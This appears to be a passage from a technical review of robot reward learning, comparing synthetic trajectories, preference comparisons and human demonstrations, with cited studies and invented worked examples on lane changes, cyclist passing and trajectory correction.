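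Learning from comparisons between trajectories let Robometer use failures that most earlier models had to discard, as part of a dataset of more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. It was 32% better (in relative terms) than earlier models at telling successful attempts from suboptimal ones. Comparisons helped even when all the original videos showed experts, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data.

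In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need examples of bad behaviour and currently get too few. They tested three models on videos of real robots that people had scored. On picking up and placing objects, the models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did. On tool use, the figure was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet all three models kept raising their scores. Giving one of the models examples of real failures improved its agreement with people.

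But Tian and colleagues are sceptical of the synthetic failures that are easiest to make. One of the three models had learned from expert videos that a program had altered to look like failures, and they argue that such alterations can't faithfully represent what happens when a robot reacts to its own mistakes. On this view, reward models need examples of the kind of bad behaviour that robots really produce.

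*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested how much the source of failure data matters. The researchers adapted the reward model Robometer with failures from four sources: a person guiding the robot arm, a person's bare hands on video, a trained policy's own attempts, and a simulator. For the simulated failures, a program replayed one successful demonstration and spoiled it at a chosen stage, for example by never closing the gripper or by letting go too early. The simulator then scored the result automatically. The researchers used each adapted model to train a real robot on three tasks.

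The original Robometer led to an average success rate of 40%. All four sources raised it, to between 60% and 73%. Hand-guided failures gave the highest rate, but each figure comes from 60 trials, so only eight successes separate the best source from the worst. The simulated failures were competitive despite looking different from the real scene, and each additional one took almost no additional resources to produce.

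In a separate test of how well the reward models ranked 250 recorded attempts, adding simulated failures improved the rankings up to about ten per task. With 25 to 30 per task, the adapted model ranked attempts worse than the original Robometer did. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also trained for longer when they had more data, so the longer training, rather than the extra failures, may have caused the decline.

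## How random scenes and trajectories are sampled

A learner gains very little from trajectories that are all bad in the same way, so the value of synthetic demonstrations depends on how they are sampled. Sadigh and colleagues write that one of the main difficulties in learning what people want from a robot is that the learned reward function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training.

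A typical procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the scene's parameters, such as the speeds of nearby cars or the positions of objects on a table, and a range for each.
2. Draw a value for every parameter, which gives a scene.
3. Discard the scene if it is impossible or hopeless, for example because two objects overlap or a crash is unavoidable, and draw again.
4. Run several controllers from the same start, or one controller with several random settings.
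5. Record each trajectory and compute its features.
6. Form pairs of trajectories.
7. Get a preference label for each pair from a person or a scripted labeller.
8. Set aside some of the scenes, with all their trajectories, for testing.

Sampling four trajectories in each of 1,000 scenes gives six pairs per scene, or 6,000 in total. Setting aside 200 whole scenes reserves 1,200 pairs for testing. If 1,200 pairs were set aside at random instead, most of their trajectories would also appear in training pairs, and the test would overstate the learner's performance. A harder test uses kinds of scenes that are missing from the training data. For example, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learned reward functions from trajectories of 19 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, then evaluated the resulting policies in all 552 of the game's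 cars.

### An invented lane change

A made-up example with simplified physics shows the steps at work. A car in the right lane of a motorway comes up behind a slower lead car and moves into the empty left lane. Each scene parameter is equally likely to take any value in its range:

| Parameter | Range | Value drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–30 m/s | 26 m/s |
| Gap to the lead car | 10–50 m | 30 m |
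| Speed of the lead car | 15–25 m/s | 20 m/s |

The lead car keeps a constant speed. A scene is discarded as hopeless if the car would hit the lead car even while braking at 6 m/s². With a closing speed of $c$, the car needs $c^2/12$ metres to slow to the lead car's speed. That is 3 metres in this scene, so it is kept. The rule discards only about one scene in 180. The lead car is faster in one scene in eight. Discarding those scenes too, because there is nothing to overtake, would leave no scene in which the car should obviously stay where it is.

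The controller follows a smooth path that takes the car 3.5 metres to the left over six seconds. Its target speed, between 18 and 32 m/s, and the amount of noise in its steering are chosen at random. The car's speed moves toward the target by 1 m/s every second.

Rollout A has a target speed of 30 m/s and little noise. After three seconds, the car has covered 82.5 metres and the lead car 60, so the gap has shrunk from 30 metres to 7.5. Rollout B has a target speed of 23 m/s and more noise. The car covers 73.5 metres in three seconds, which leaves a gap of 16.5 metres. "Clearance" here is the gap at three seconds, when the car is halfway across and only just out of the lead car's path. "Progress" is the distance covered in six seconds. Suppose the noise raises the peak sideways jerk from about 1 m/s³ on the planned path to 1.2 in A and 2.8 in B.

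| Feature | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (m) | 172 | 142.5 | −29.5 |
| Clearance (m) | 7.5 | 16.5 | +9 |
| Peak jerk (m/s³) | 1.2 | 2.8 | +1.6 |

A scripted labeller gives 0.05 points per metre of progress and 0.4 per metre of clearance, and subtracts 0.5 per unit of jerk. Trajectory A scores 11.0 and trajectory B scores 12.3, so the labeller marks B as better. If it instead sampled its choice from the Bradley–Terry model, it would pick B 79% of the time.

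Neither rollout is good. B wobbles and is still behind the lead car after six seconds. A reaches the lead car's rear bumper after 3.8 seconds, with only about 0.8 metres between the sides of the two cars. A person watching A would probably notice this narrow side clearance, but it isn't one of the features. If it made the person choose B, the learner would attribute the choice to B's larger gap or, worse, its extra jerk.

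The example also shows how random sampling can produce less variety than it seems to. If the initial gap had been 40 metres, both clearances would have been 10 metres larger and the differences between A and B would have been the same. Changing the lead car's speed also shifts both clearances equally. This controller ignores the lead car, so two of the three scene parameters have no effect on what a linear reward function can learn from pairs that share a scene. They would matter if the controller reacted to the lead car, or if the reward function were not linear. (An extra 9 metres probably means more to a car 2 metres from a bumper than to one 40 metres away.)

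The controller also limits the trade-offs in the data. Within a scene, only the target speed affects progress and clearance, and a difference in speed between two rollouts never shrinks. A rollout that is one metre behind another after three seconds is therefore at least two metres behind after six. Each extra metre of clearance means at least two metres less progress, so a person who would give up 1.5 metres of progress for it would give the same labels as one who would give up only 0.5. Drawing more target speeds wouldn't help, but randomising when the lane change begins would, because starting earlier increases clearance without reducing progress.

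### Where varied behaviour comes from

Researchers have several ways to make a controller's behaviour vary, and each leaves something out:

| Source of behaviour | What it makes common | What it almost never produces |
|---|---|---|
| Random control inputs | Drifting, swerving, leaving the road | A completed manoeuvre |
| Noise added to a competent controller | Shaky or bent versions of normal behaviour | Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim |
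| A planner with random cost weights | Purposeful behaviour with different trade-offs | Clumsiness |
| Controllers built for different goals | Distinct styles, such as aggressive and timid | Styles that nobody thought to build |
| A generative simulator run with different random seeds | Plausible traffic, plus the model's usual mistakes | Anything the model considers very improbable |

Random control inputs need the least design work. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) built a pool of 500,000 pairs of trajectories by sampling starting states and sequences of control inputs. In their driving task, they kept the other car's actions fixed to make the trajectories more realistic. Random inputs work best in short, simple tasks. In longer tasks, they tend to cancel out. For example, after 60 random nudges of a steering wheel, each equally likely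 to go left or right, the wheel is typically about eight nudges from where it started, so long, steady turns are rare.

Adding noise to a competent controller keeps the behaviour near the task. D-REX does this by replacing some of a policy's actions with random ones, which makes the motion jerky. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, bent whole trajectories instead. They drew 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions for a simulated robot arm and computed the shortest path between each pair. They then picked up to three states along each path and pushed the arm in a random direction at each one:

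$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi + \mu A^{-1}\tilde{u}$$

Here $\xi$ is the original path, $\tilde{u}$ is the push, which is zero except at the chosen state, and $\mu$ is a random size. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ spreads the push over the neighbouring states, so that the path bends smoothly. Some of the bent paths carry a cup over a laptop or close to a person, and the simulated users' preferences in the study depended on these differences. But every path began as an efficient route to a goal, so none of them include hesitation or attempts at something else.

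A recorded human drive can take the place of the competent controller. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, start from a four-second log of a person driving and choose a random offset $u$ for its end point, forwards or backwards and to either side. They shift every earlier position by $b(r)u$, where $r$ runs from 0 at the first recorded position to 1 at the last and

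$$b(r) = 6r^5 - 15r^4 + 10r^3$$

Halfway through the drive, $b$ is 0.5, so a drive that ends 2 metres further left is 1 metre further left at that point. The times stay the same, so a forward offset makes the car faster. A simulator then runs each altered drive among the recorded traffic and scores it from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. The other cars repeat their recorded movements, so the data don't include how a driver would react to being cut off.

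Rao and colleagues use a quarter of the search to explore widely and the rest to try offsets near those that have already scored well. For each scene, they keep 3,072 drives from across the range of scores, including failures, to train a network that predicts the scores. The planner learns to reproduce only drives that score at least 0.95, get full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and differ from one another by at least 25 centimetres on average. About 27 drives per scene met these criteria, for a total of 2.61 million.

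A planner with random cost weights produces competent behaviour with varied priorities. One draw might weight speed most heavily and the next clearance. If every weight is positive, the planner never chooses a trajectory that is worse than another available one on every feature, because that trajectory would score lower under any positive weights. The pairs therefore show trade-offs rather than obvious mistakes. Training a separate policy for each reward function has a similar effect, although training may also produce poor policies. Muslimani and colleagues did this for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of the resulting clips.

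For the racing game, the same researchers needed controllers with different goals. They used 56 trajectories from the game's built-in drivers for learning to drive fast. For learning aggressive and timid styles, they trained a policy with an adjustable driving style and recorded 79 races. This method produces a known kind of variety efficiently, but someone must know in advance which styles matter.

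A generative traffic simulator learns from recorded traffic how vehicles tend to move, and every run is a new random draw, so it needs no list of styles. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses 32 runs from each starting scene. Rare behaviour will still be missing from most scenes. For example, a mistake that occurs in one run out of 1,000 will appear in the 32 runs for only about 3% of scenes.

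### Which trajectories to compare

Bıyık and Sadigh define a query as one starting state, one set of actions for the other vehicles, and two sequences of actions for the robot. Everything outside the robot's control is then the same in both trajectories, so the label reflects only what the robot did.

Pairs from different scenes offer more variety but are riskier. If the cautious rollout B had started only 15 metres behind the lead car, its clearance would have been 1.5 metres, and the scripted labeller would have preferred A. That is a good label from a scripted labeller, and such pairs break the link between progress and clearance that limited the same-scene comparisons. But a person might make allowances for the difficult start and still prefer B, and the label would then reflect the driver's skill in the circumstances rather than the features of the trajectory.

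In the racing study, Muslimani and colleagues drew 1,429 random pairs from the 56 trajectories to learn preferences for speed, and preferred the trajectory with the shorter lap time. Because there were so many cars, most pairs probably compared different cars, so a shorter time could reflect a faster car instead of faster driving. For aggressive and timid styles, they compared only trajectories from the same car, which removed that problem but gave only 118 pairs.

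The next choice is whether to compare whole trajectories or segments. Segments provide far more training examples, but a segment usually gets the label of the whole trajectory, and the reason for that label may be in another part of the trajectory. In the lane-change example, A and B are almost identical for the first half second, yet a pair of clips from that period would still be labeled as if B were better.

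T-REX reduces one form of this problem by never starting the better trajectory's clip earlier than the worse one's. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better on the Atari games than choosing both clips freely, perhaps partly because it encourages reward functions that rise as the game advances. In the racing game Enduro, short clips didn't work at all, so they used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories with some frames left out.

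A reward that rises over time helps only if later states are better. In the lane change, the rule would often pair a late clip of B, when the car is in the left lane, with an early clip of A, when the car is in the right lane. A reward function could fit those labels by rewarding the left lane, even though both cars end up there.

A designer can also keep only the pairs that matter for the final decision. Rao and colleagues' planner produces 64 candidate drives and chooses the best, so putting the 50th and 60th in the right order would not change its choice. In one version of their training, they therefore compare two candidates only if at least one is among the top eight and their scores differ by more than 0.005. Pairs with larger score differences count for more.

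### Choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random

Random pairs waste labels, because many of them ask about something the learner already knows. In active selection, a program uses the labels so far to decide which pair to show next. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the objective that Sadigh and colleagues introduced for this purpose:

$$\max_{x^0,\,u_R,\,u_A,\,u_B}\ \min\big\{\,E[1 - P(A \succ B)],\ E[1 - P(B \succ A)]\,\big\}$$

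Here $x^0$ is the starting state, $u_R$ the actions of the other agents, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ the two sequences of actions that produce trajectories A and B. The average $E$ is over the weights that are still plausible. If the person answers A, each set of weights loses a share $1 - P(A \succ B)$ of its probability (before rescaling), so the weights that made B most likely lose the most. The minimum is the smaller of the amounts that the two possible answers would remove, and the program searches for the question that makes it as large as possible.

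The objective has a flaw, which three invented pairs make visible. The last column gives the information gain, an alternative that measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights:

| Chance of preferring B under the plausible weights | Removed for certain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 under half of them, 0.1 under the other half | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 under all of them | 0.1 | 0 bits |
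| 0.5 under all of them, because A and B are identical | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The first measure gives the highest possible score to a choice between two identical trajectories, while information gain correctly gives it no value. (For speed, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with the smaller of 1 and $e^{R(A)-R(B)}$, an approximation that would give the identical pair a score of 0.) Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain because it produces questions that people find easier to answer, with the same computational complexity.

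Very different trajectories can also be hard to compare, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that each person has an ideal point $w$ and that judgements become noisier as the options $p$ and $q$ get further from it:

$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\left(\frac{\|w-q\|^2 - \|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4 + \|w-p\|^4}}\right)$$

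Here $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. With $\sigma_0 = 0.3$ and the logistic function for $\Phi$, someone whose ideal target speed is 25 m/s would choose 24 over 28 m/s with a probability of 0.95. They would choose 24.1 over 24 with a probability of only 0.62, and 10 over 42 with a probability of only 0.64, since 10 and 42 are both far from the ideal.

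Their method computes a good pair directly instead of searching a list of candidates. It places the two options on either side of the current best guess, a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which the guess is least certain. The researchers used it to tune the settings of a controller that steers a simulated robot along a path. In all four tests, it led to lower tracking errors than randomly drawn settings. Active selection from a list of candidates also consistently beat random settings, and in some tests it matched the new method.

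Finding the best pair can take longer than a person is willing to wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, optimising the trajectories directly averaged 79 seconds per question. Their alternative computes the feature differences once for the pool of 500,000 random pairs, finds the 200 most informative pairs and picks ten to ask about together. The ten should differ from one another, so the most successful version repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs on the shortlist and drops the less informative one. This took about 5.5 seconds per question.

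Random questions did poorly across the five simulated tasks because so many were redundant. Direct optimisation also did poorly in two tasks, Lunar Lander and throwing a ball at a basket, probably because it got stuck on locally optimal questions, whereas choosing from a random pool avoided this problem. Active selection can therefore work well when it chooses from randomly sampled questions. In a study with ten people where the car's speed was fixed, 70 questions were enough to produce sensible steering. One participant preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another mistook some collisions for near misses.

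### Designing the scene as well

Selecting pairs well can't help if no trajectories in the scene would reveal the preference. If every route to a customer's door is paved, no pair of routes can show whether the customer minds a delivery robot crossing the grass. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues therefore search over scenes and trajectories together. For each candidate scene, their program samples sets of weights that fit the labels so far and keeps a few that differ widely. It plans the best trajectory under each set and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search uses the results to choose the next scene, changing the wind in Lunar Lander, the objects on a table or the surfaces of the streets.

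With ten simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the tabletop task and 0.906 in street navigation. Tung and colleagues also tested methods that drew scenes at random, allowing them as many scenes as CRED examined. CRED did better than all of them, except that random trajectories in random scenes were competitive in navigation. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so their features varied more.

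People found such trajectories harder to judge. In a study with 25 participants, each answered six questions per task under each of three methods. The figures are medians:

| | CRED | Random trajectories in random scenes | Current best guess plus random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
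| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage over random trajectories in tabletop accuracy was not statistically significant. To measure accuracy, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows how efficiently the questions elicit a preference someone already has in mind, and people with vaguer preferences might do worse.

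CRED needs more computation than random sampling because it has to plan a new set of trajectories for every scene it considers. Like other planners, it only shows trajectories that are the best under some plausible reward function, so people rarely see a failed or clumsy attempt. A reward function trained only on their answers may be unreliable when a robot fails or moves clumsily.

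## The case for human demonstrations

A program can vary only what somebody thought to let it vary, and people want many things from a robot that they would never think to list. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two simulated robots whose designers left something out. One was supposed to slide a block across a table but slid the table instead. The other, a car rewarded for keeping up its speed on a highway, spun rapidly in circles. A person showing either robot what to do would have avoided these mistakes without foreseeing them.

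People can also respond to things that a simulator leaves out. In the invented lane change, a real driver would probably leave more room between the sides of the two cars, although that gap wasn't one of the features. The driver might also avoid loose gravel or hang back from someone who is looking at a phone. A learner can use the driver's reaction to the gravel only if the recording shows the gravel and the reward function can depend on it. But if a driver keeps swerving in ways that the listed features can't explain, designers have a clue that a feature is missing.

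Some tasks have no controller to produce synthetic demonstrations. Suppose someone wants a robot to fold a crumpled shirt. Random movements will almost never fold it, adding noise only works if there is already a competent controller, and a planner needs a good model of how cloth moves. A person steering the robot remotely might manage a passable fold after some practice.

Where a controller exists, it often relies on privileged state (exact simulator information, such as object poses, that a deployed robot would not have). It may also need a test for success. Writing one for a folded shirt requires deciding how flat and square the shirt must be, which is a large part of the goal the robot was supposed to learn. This objection is strong against T-REX's game-playing demonstrations, which came from an agent trained on the true score. It is weaker when the controller only has to produce varied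 behaviour and people judge it, because nobody has to define success in advance.

### What one demonstration rules out

A good demonstration can give more information than a preference label, which gives one bit, because it is evidence against every alternative the person could have chosen. If a driver picks the best of eight possible routes past a cyclist, that choice shows that the route is better than each of the other seven. Finding the best route from pairwise labels takes at least seven comparisons, because each of the other routes must lose at least one.

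In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in a small grid world. They assumed that demonstrators make no mistakes, so every action in a demonstration rules out any weights under which another action would have been better. Five demonstrations left a smaller range of possible weights than five comparisons did. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smaller range, because they can also rank inferior trajectories against each other. Optimal demonstrations also lost their early advantage in the Bayesian REX comparison.

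Demonstrations also have an advantage when nobody chooses the comparisons carefully. In a second grid world, which contained lava, the two trajectories in a randomly drawn pair seldom differed in whether the robot touched the lava, so many labels gave little information about the most important feature. Comparisons and demonstrations both led to nearly perfect behaviour when an algorithm chose the feedback carefully, but that algorithm needed a teacher who already knew the true reward.

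The scene also limits what a demonstration can reveal. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in others. Palan and colleagues add that people find it hard to devise an informative set of scenes, and that building them for a physical robot may cost too much. A simulator has the advantage in providing these scenes.

### The maximum-entropy model

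People do make mistakes, which most methods allow for by treating a demonstrator as noisily rational. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}}$$

The sum is over every trajectory the person could have taken. Later researchers added $\beta$ to represent skill, and the original model is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1$. In that case, trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and one more point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

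The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Of the many probability distributions with the same average features as the demonstrations, they chose the one with the highest entropy. It is the most evenly spread, so it adds no preference that the data don't require. To fit the weights, a program compares the average features of the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the demonstrations have more clearance than predicted, the program raises the weight on clearance. It stops when the averages match.

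With only two possible trajectories, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the idea to many kinds of behaviour, including pushing a robot away or turning it off. They treat each behaviour as a noisy choice from a set of options that is often implicit.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of sharp turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out from training. Predictions that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance driven, while the model's predictions matched 78.8%. The model also learned a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each extra road segment, a preference that the drivers may never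 have put into words. The researchers still had to choose the features, though, and accurate predictions of drivers' routes don't necessarily show what passengers want.

### How a clumsy demonstration misleads the model

Suppose that the learner is considering two kinds of driver. A careful driver's reward is 2 points per metre of clearance, minus 0.1 per second of delay. A hasty driver's is 0.5 per metre, minus 0.2 per second. There are three ways to pass a cyclist, and $\beta$ is 1:

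| Pass | Clearance | Delay | Reward, careful | Reward, hasty | Probability, careful | Probability, hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.5 m | 2 s | 0.8 | −0.15 | 12% | 53% |
| Medium | 1.2 m | 6 s | 1.8 | −0.6 | 31% | 34% |
| Wide | 1.8 m | 12 s | 2.4 | −1.5 | 57% | 14% |

The demonstrator is careful and means to pass wide, but the simulator's steering is too sensitive and the car drifts into a tight pass. If the learner started with even odds, its probability that the driver is hasty is now 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.12), or about 82%. Two more tight passes raise it to 99%. Errors in random directions would tend to cancel out, but the learner can't distinguish a steady drift in one direction from a preference. If asked to compare the tight and wide passes, this driver would have had an 83% chance of answering correctly, as calculated earlier.

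The damage depends on how skilled the learner assumes the driver to be:

| Assumed skill β | Belief in "hasty" after one tight pass | Belief in "careful" after one wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% |

Overestimating a demonstrator's skill is worse than underestimating it, because it makes the learner nearly certain of a wrong conclusion after a bad demonstration, while underestimating only makes it slower to learn from good ones. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in grid-world simulations and recommend leaning toward an underestimate.

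Their simulations also qualify the argument that demonstrations carry more information. When simulated people were highly skilled, the best demonstration request was more informative than the best comparison. Comparisons were more informative when the people were very noisy, even though $\beta$ was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, and many of those reveal little about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two trajectories that differ in an important way.

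### How the interface changes a demonstration

People are likely to be clumsy when they demonstrate a task by controlling a robot. Palan and colleagues point out that remote controls are noisy, and that many are unintuitive because they have fewer directions of movement than the robot.

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared three interfaces for demonstrating tasks to a robot arm: guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a one-handed desktop joystick. One person, who had practised equally with all three, gave 100 demonstrations with each interface for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a sanitiser pump. The researchers then trained policies to copy the demonstrations and tested each policy 20 times.

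Hand-guiding gave the best policies for the drawer and the glass. It did worse on the pump because the recording captured the arm's positions but not the force of the person's push. Replaying those positions didn't operate the pump at first, and the researchers' correction made the recorded actions jerky. The same person doing the same task therefore produced quite different data with each interface. A spacemouse, for example, makes straight lines easy, so a reward learner might infer that its user prefers them.

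Li and colleagues also asked 12 students to try all three interfaces. The students needed less practice with hand-guiding and found it less frustrating but more physically tiring. Most would choose a remote control for large-scale data collection. Six of them had little or no experience of training robots. Their demonstrations were so noisy and varied so much between people that the researchers left them out of the analysis of data quality. This is a problem for learning ordinary users' preferences from demonstrations. However, the policies in this study copied actions, and a method that infers a reward might tolerate more noise.

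Hand-guiding covered a narrower range of states than remote control. Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from virtual reality produced better policies than either source alone. On the glass task, though, the mixture succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 70% for hand-guiding alone, a difference of one trial in 20.

### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Better interfaces wouldn't help if people's behaviour differs from what they want a machine to do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested for this difference with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as merging and turning at traffic lights.

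In a later session, the students rode as passengers through a selection of these tasks, combined into four. They experienced each in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving from its quirks. After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as following distance and speed in turns.

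Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = 0.012). On each task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. Defensiveness correlated at 0.86 between the style a student preferred and the style they believed was theirs, but at only 0.40 between the believed style and the real one. One student, who did not recognize their own drive, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

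The size of the gap is uncertain. The significance test treats repeated ratings from 15 people as about 60 separate observations, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another, where a slowing car forces a lane change, students preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. The simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the car seemed to go, and the students could choose among only four styles.

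The study raises a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning from a user's own driving, since even a perfect reconstruction of the driver's reward could produce a car that the driver doesn't want. The problem is less serious when users compare human demonstrations instead. The defensive style that students often preferred was itself a human demonstration, and they could recognise that they liked it without being able to drive that way.

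What people want may also be unacceptable to others. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who would rather roll through a stop sign, which is illegal, than stop. Its scoring rule gives positive scores to trajectories that obey the traffic rules and negative scores to those that break them, whatever weights the program learns, so no set of preferences can rank rolling through the sign above a legal stop.

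### Estimating skill and preferences together

Defenders of human demonstrations can reply that a learner doesn't have to assume a skill level, because it can estimate each person's skill from the same demonstrations. In the cyclist example, suppose the driver may be careful or hasty, and either skilled ($\beta = 3$) or clumsy ($\beta = 0.2$), with all four combinations equally likely at first. The actual driver is careful but clumsy, and makes two tight passes and one wide one. A learner that assumed the driver was skilled would be more than 99% sure that the driver is hasty. A learner that also estimated skill would be 89% sure that the driver is clumsy and only 62% sure that the driver is hasty.

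The method's estimate still favours the wrong conclusion, but much less strongly. If all three passes had been tight, it would have given an 87% chance that the driver is skilled and a 96% chance that the driver is hasty. The method can detect erratic driving, but it interprets a consistent error as skilful pursuit of a different aim.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) developed a method of this kind in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*. In simulations, learning preferences under a wrong assumption about skill led to losses about 100 times as large as estimating skill and preferences together, although the researchers had deliberately made the assumption badly wrong. They then applied the method to earlier recordings of six people steering a simulated warehouse robot. Each person had marked restricted areas and preferred roads, with directions of travel,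 on a floor plan, then driven the robot to a target once.

The method considered 95 combinations of preferences and skill. The researchers then computed the best route under each person's inferred preferences. In this table, higher noise means less skill, and the weights are for a short route, avoiding restricted areas and using the roads, in that order:

| User | Noise | Inferred weights | Steps driven | Steps in computed route | Wrong-way steps driven | Wrong-way steps in computed route |
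|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 148 | 122 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 120 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 | 168 | 132 | 36 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 162 | 112 | 23 | 37 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 118 | 15 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 176 | 110 | 40 | 0 |

All the computed routes were shorter than the ones people drove, and for four of the six users they also broke the direction rules much less often. User 8 drove the farthest and broke those rules most often, yet the route computed for User 8 was the shortest and broke none. This is what we would expect if a learner can recover a sensible aim from a poor demonstration.

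The weights are less convincing. Users 5 and 8 had marked areas that the robot must not enter, but the method gave no weight to avoiding them. User 5 had steered into them six times, while user 8 never had. The method also gave no weight to the roads that users 1 and 6 had drawn, and the route it computed for user 6 went the wrong way more often than user 6 had. Nobody knew the users' true preferences, so the study can't show whether these weights were mistakes or people cared less about their own rules than the floor plans suggested.

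Researchers can measure skill separately by asking people to demonstrate a goal the researchers already know. Ghosal and colleagues did this with seven people in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. Estimating skill from four of the reward functions improved what the program learned from demonstrations of the fifth. It made less difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, however, a single number for skill couldn't represent every kind of error. Estimating that number helped when simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out.

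A well-chosen comparison might resolve the ambiguity when more demonstrations don't. User 7's drive fit both a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads and a clumsy one who didn't care about the restricted areas. Asking user 7 to choose between a road route that cuts through a restricted area and an off-road route that goes around it would help show which explanation is right.

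## The case for combining human and synthetic data

If a robot asked user 7 to choose between two new routes, it would be combining human and synthetic data, because user 7 drove the original trajectory and a planner would produce the new ones. The argument for combining them deliberately is that people can usually recognise what they want, but they produce trajectories slowly and often clumsily. A program can produce thousands overnight, but without information about which ones people would like. Researchers have divided the work in ways that require very different amounts of human effort, from pushing a robot's arm to providing only a few initial demonstrations.

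### Slightly improving a poor proposal

In coactive learning, the robot proposes a trajectory and a person makes it slightly better. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, used this method to teach a robot arm to move groceries at a checkout. In each round, a planner samples trajectories for the scene $x$, and the program ranks each trajectory $y$ by its score $w \cdot \phi(x, y)$, a weighted sum of its features. The user either accepts the top trajectory or supplies a better one, $\bar{y}$. The program then adds the difference in features to the weights:

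$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \phi(x, \bar{y}) - \phi(x, y)$$

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water past a laptop. It scores trajectories on clearance from the laptop, with a weight of 0.1, and directness, with a weight of 0.5:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Directness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

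The robot proposes A, and the user pushes the arm a little further from the laptop, which produces B. B has 0.2 more clearance than A and 0.1 less directness, so the weights become 0.3 for clearance and 0.4 for directness. B now scores higher than A, but C, which the user has never seen, scores higher than both. If C swings too wide, the user can correct it in the next round.

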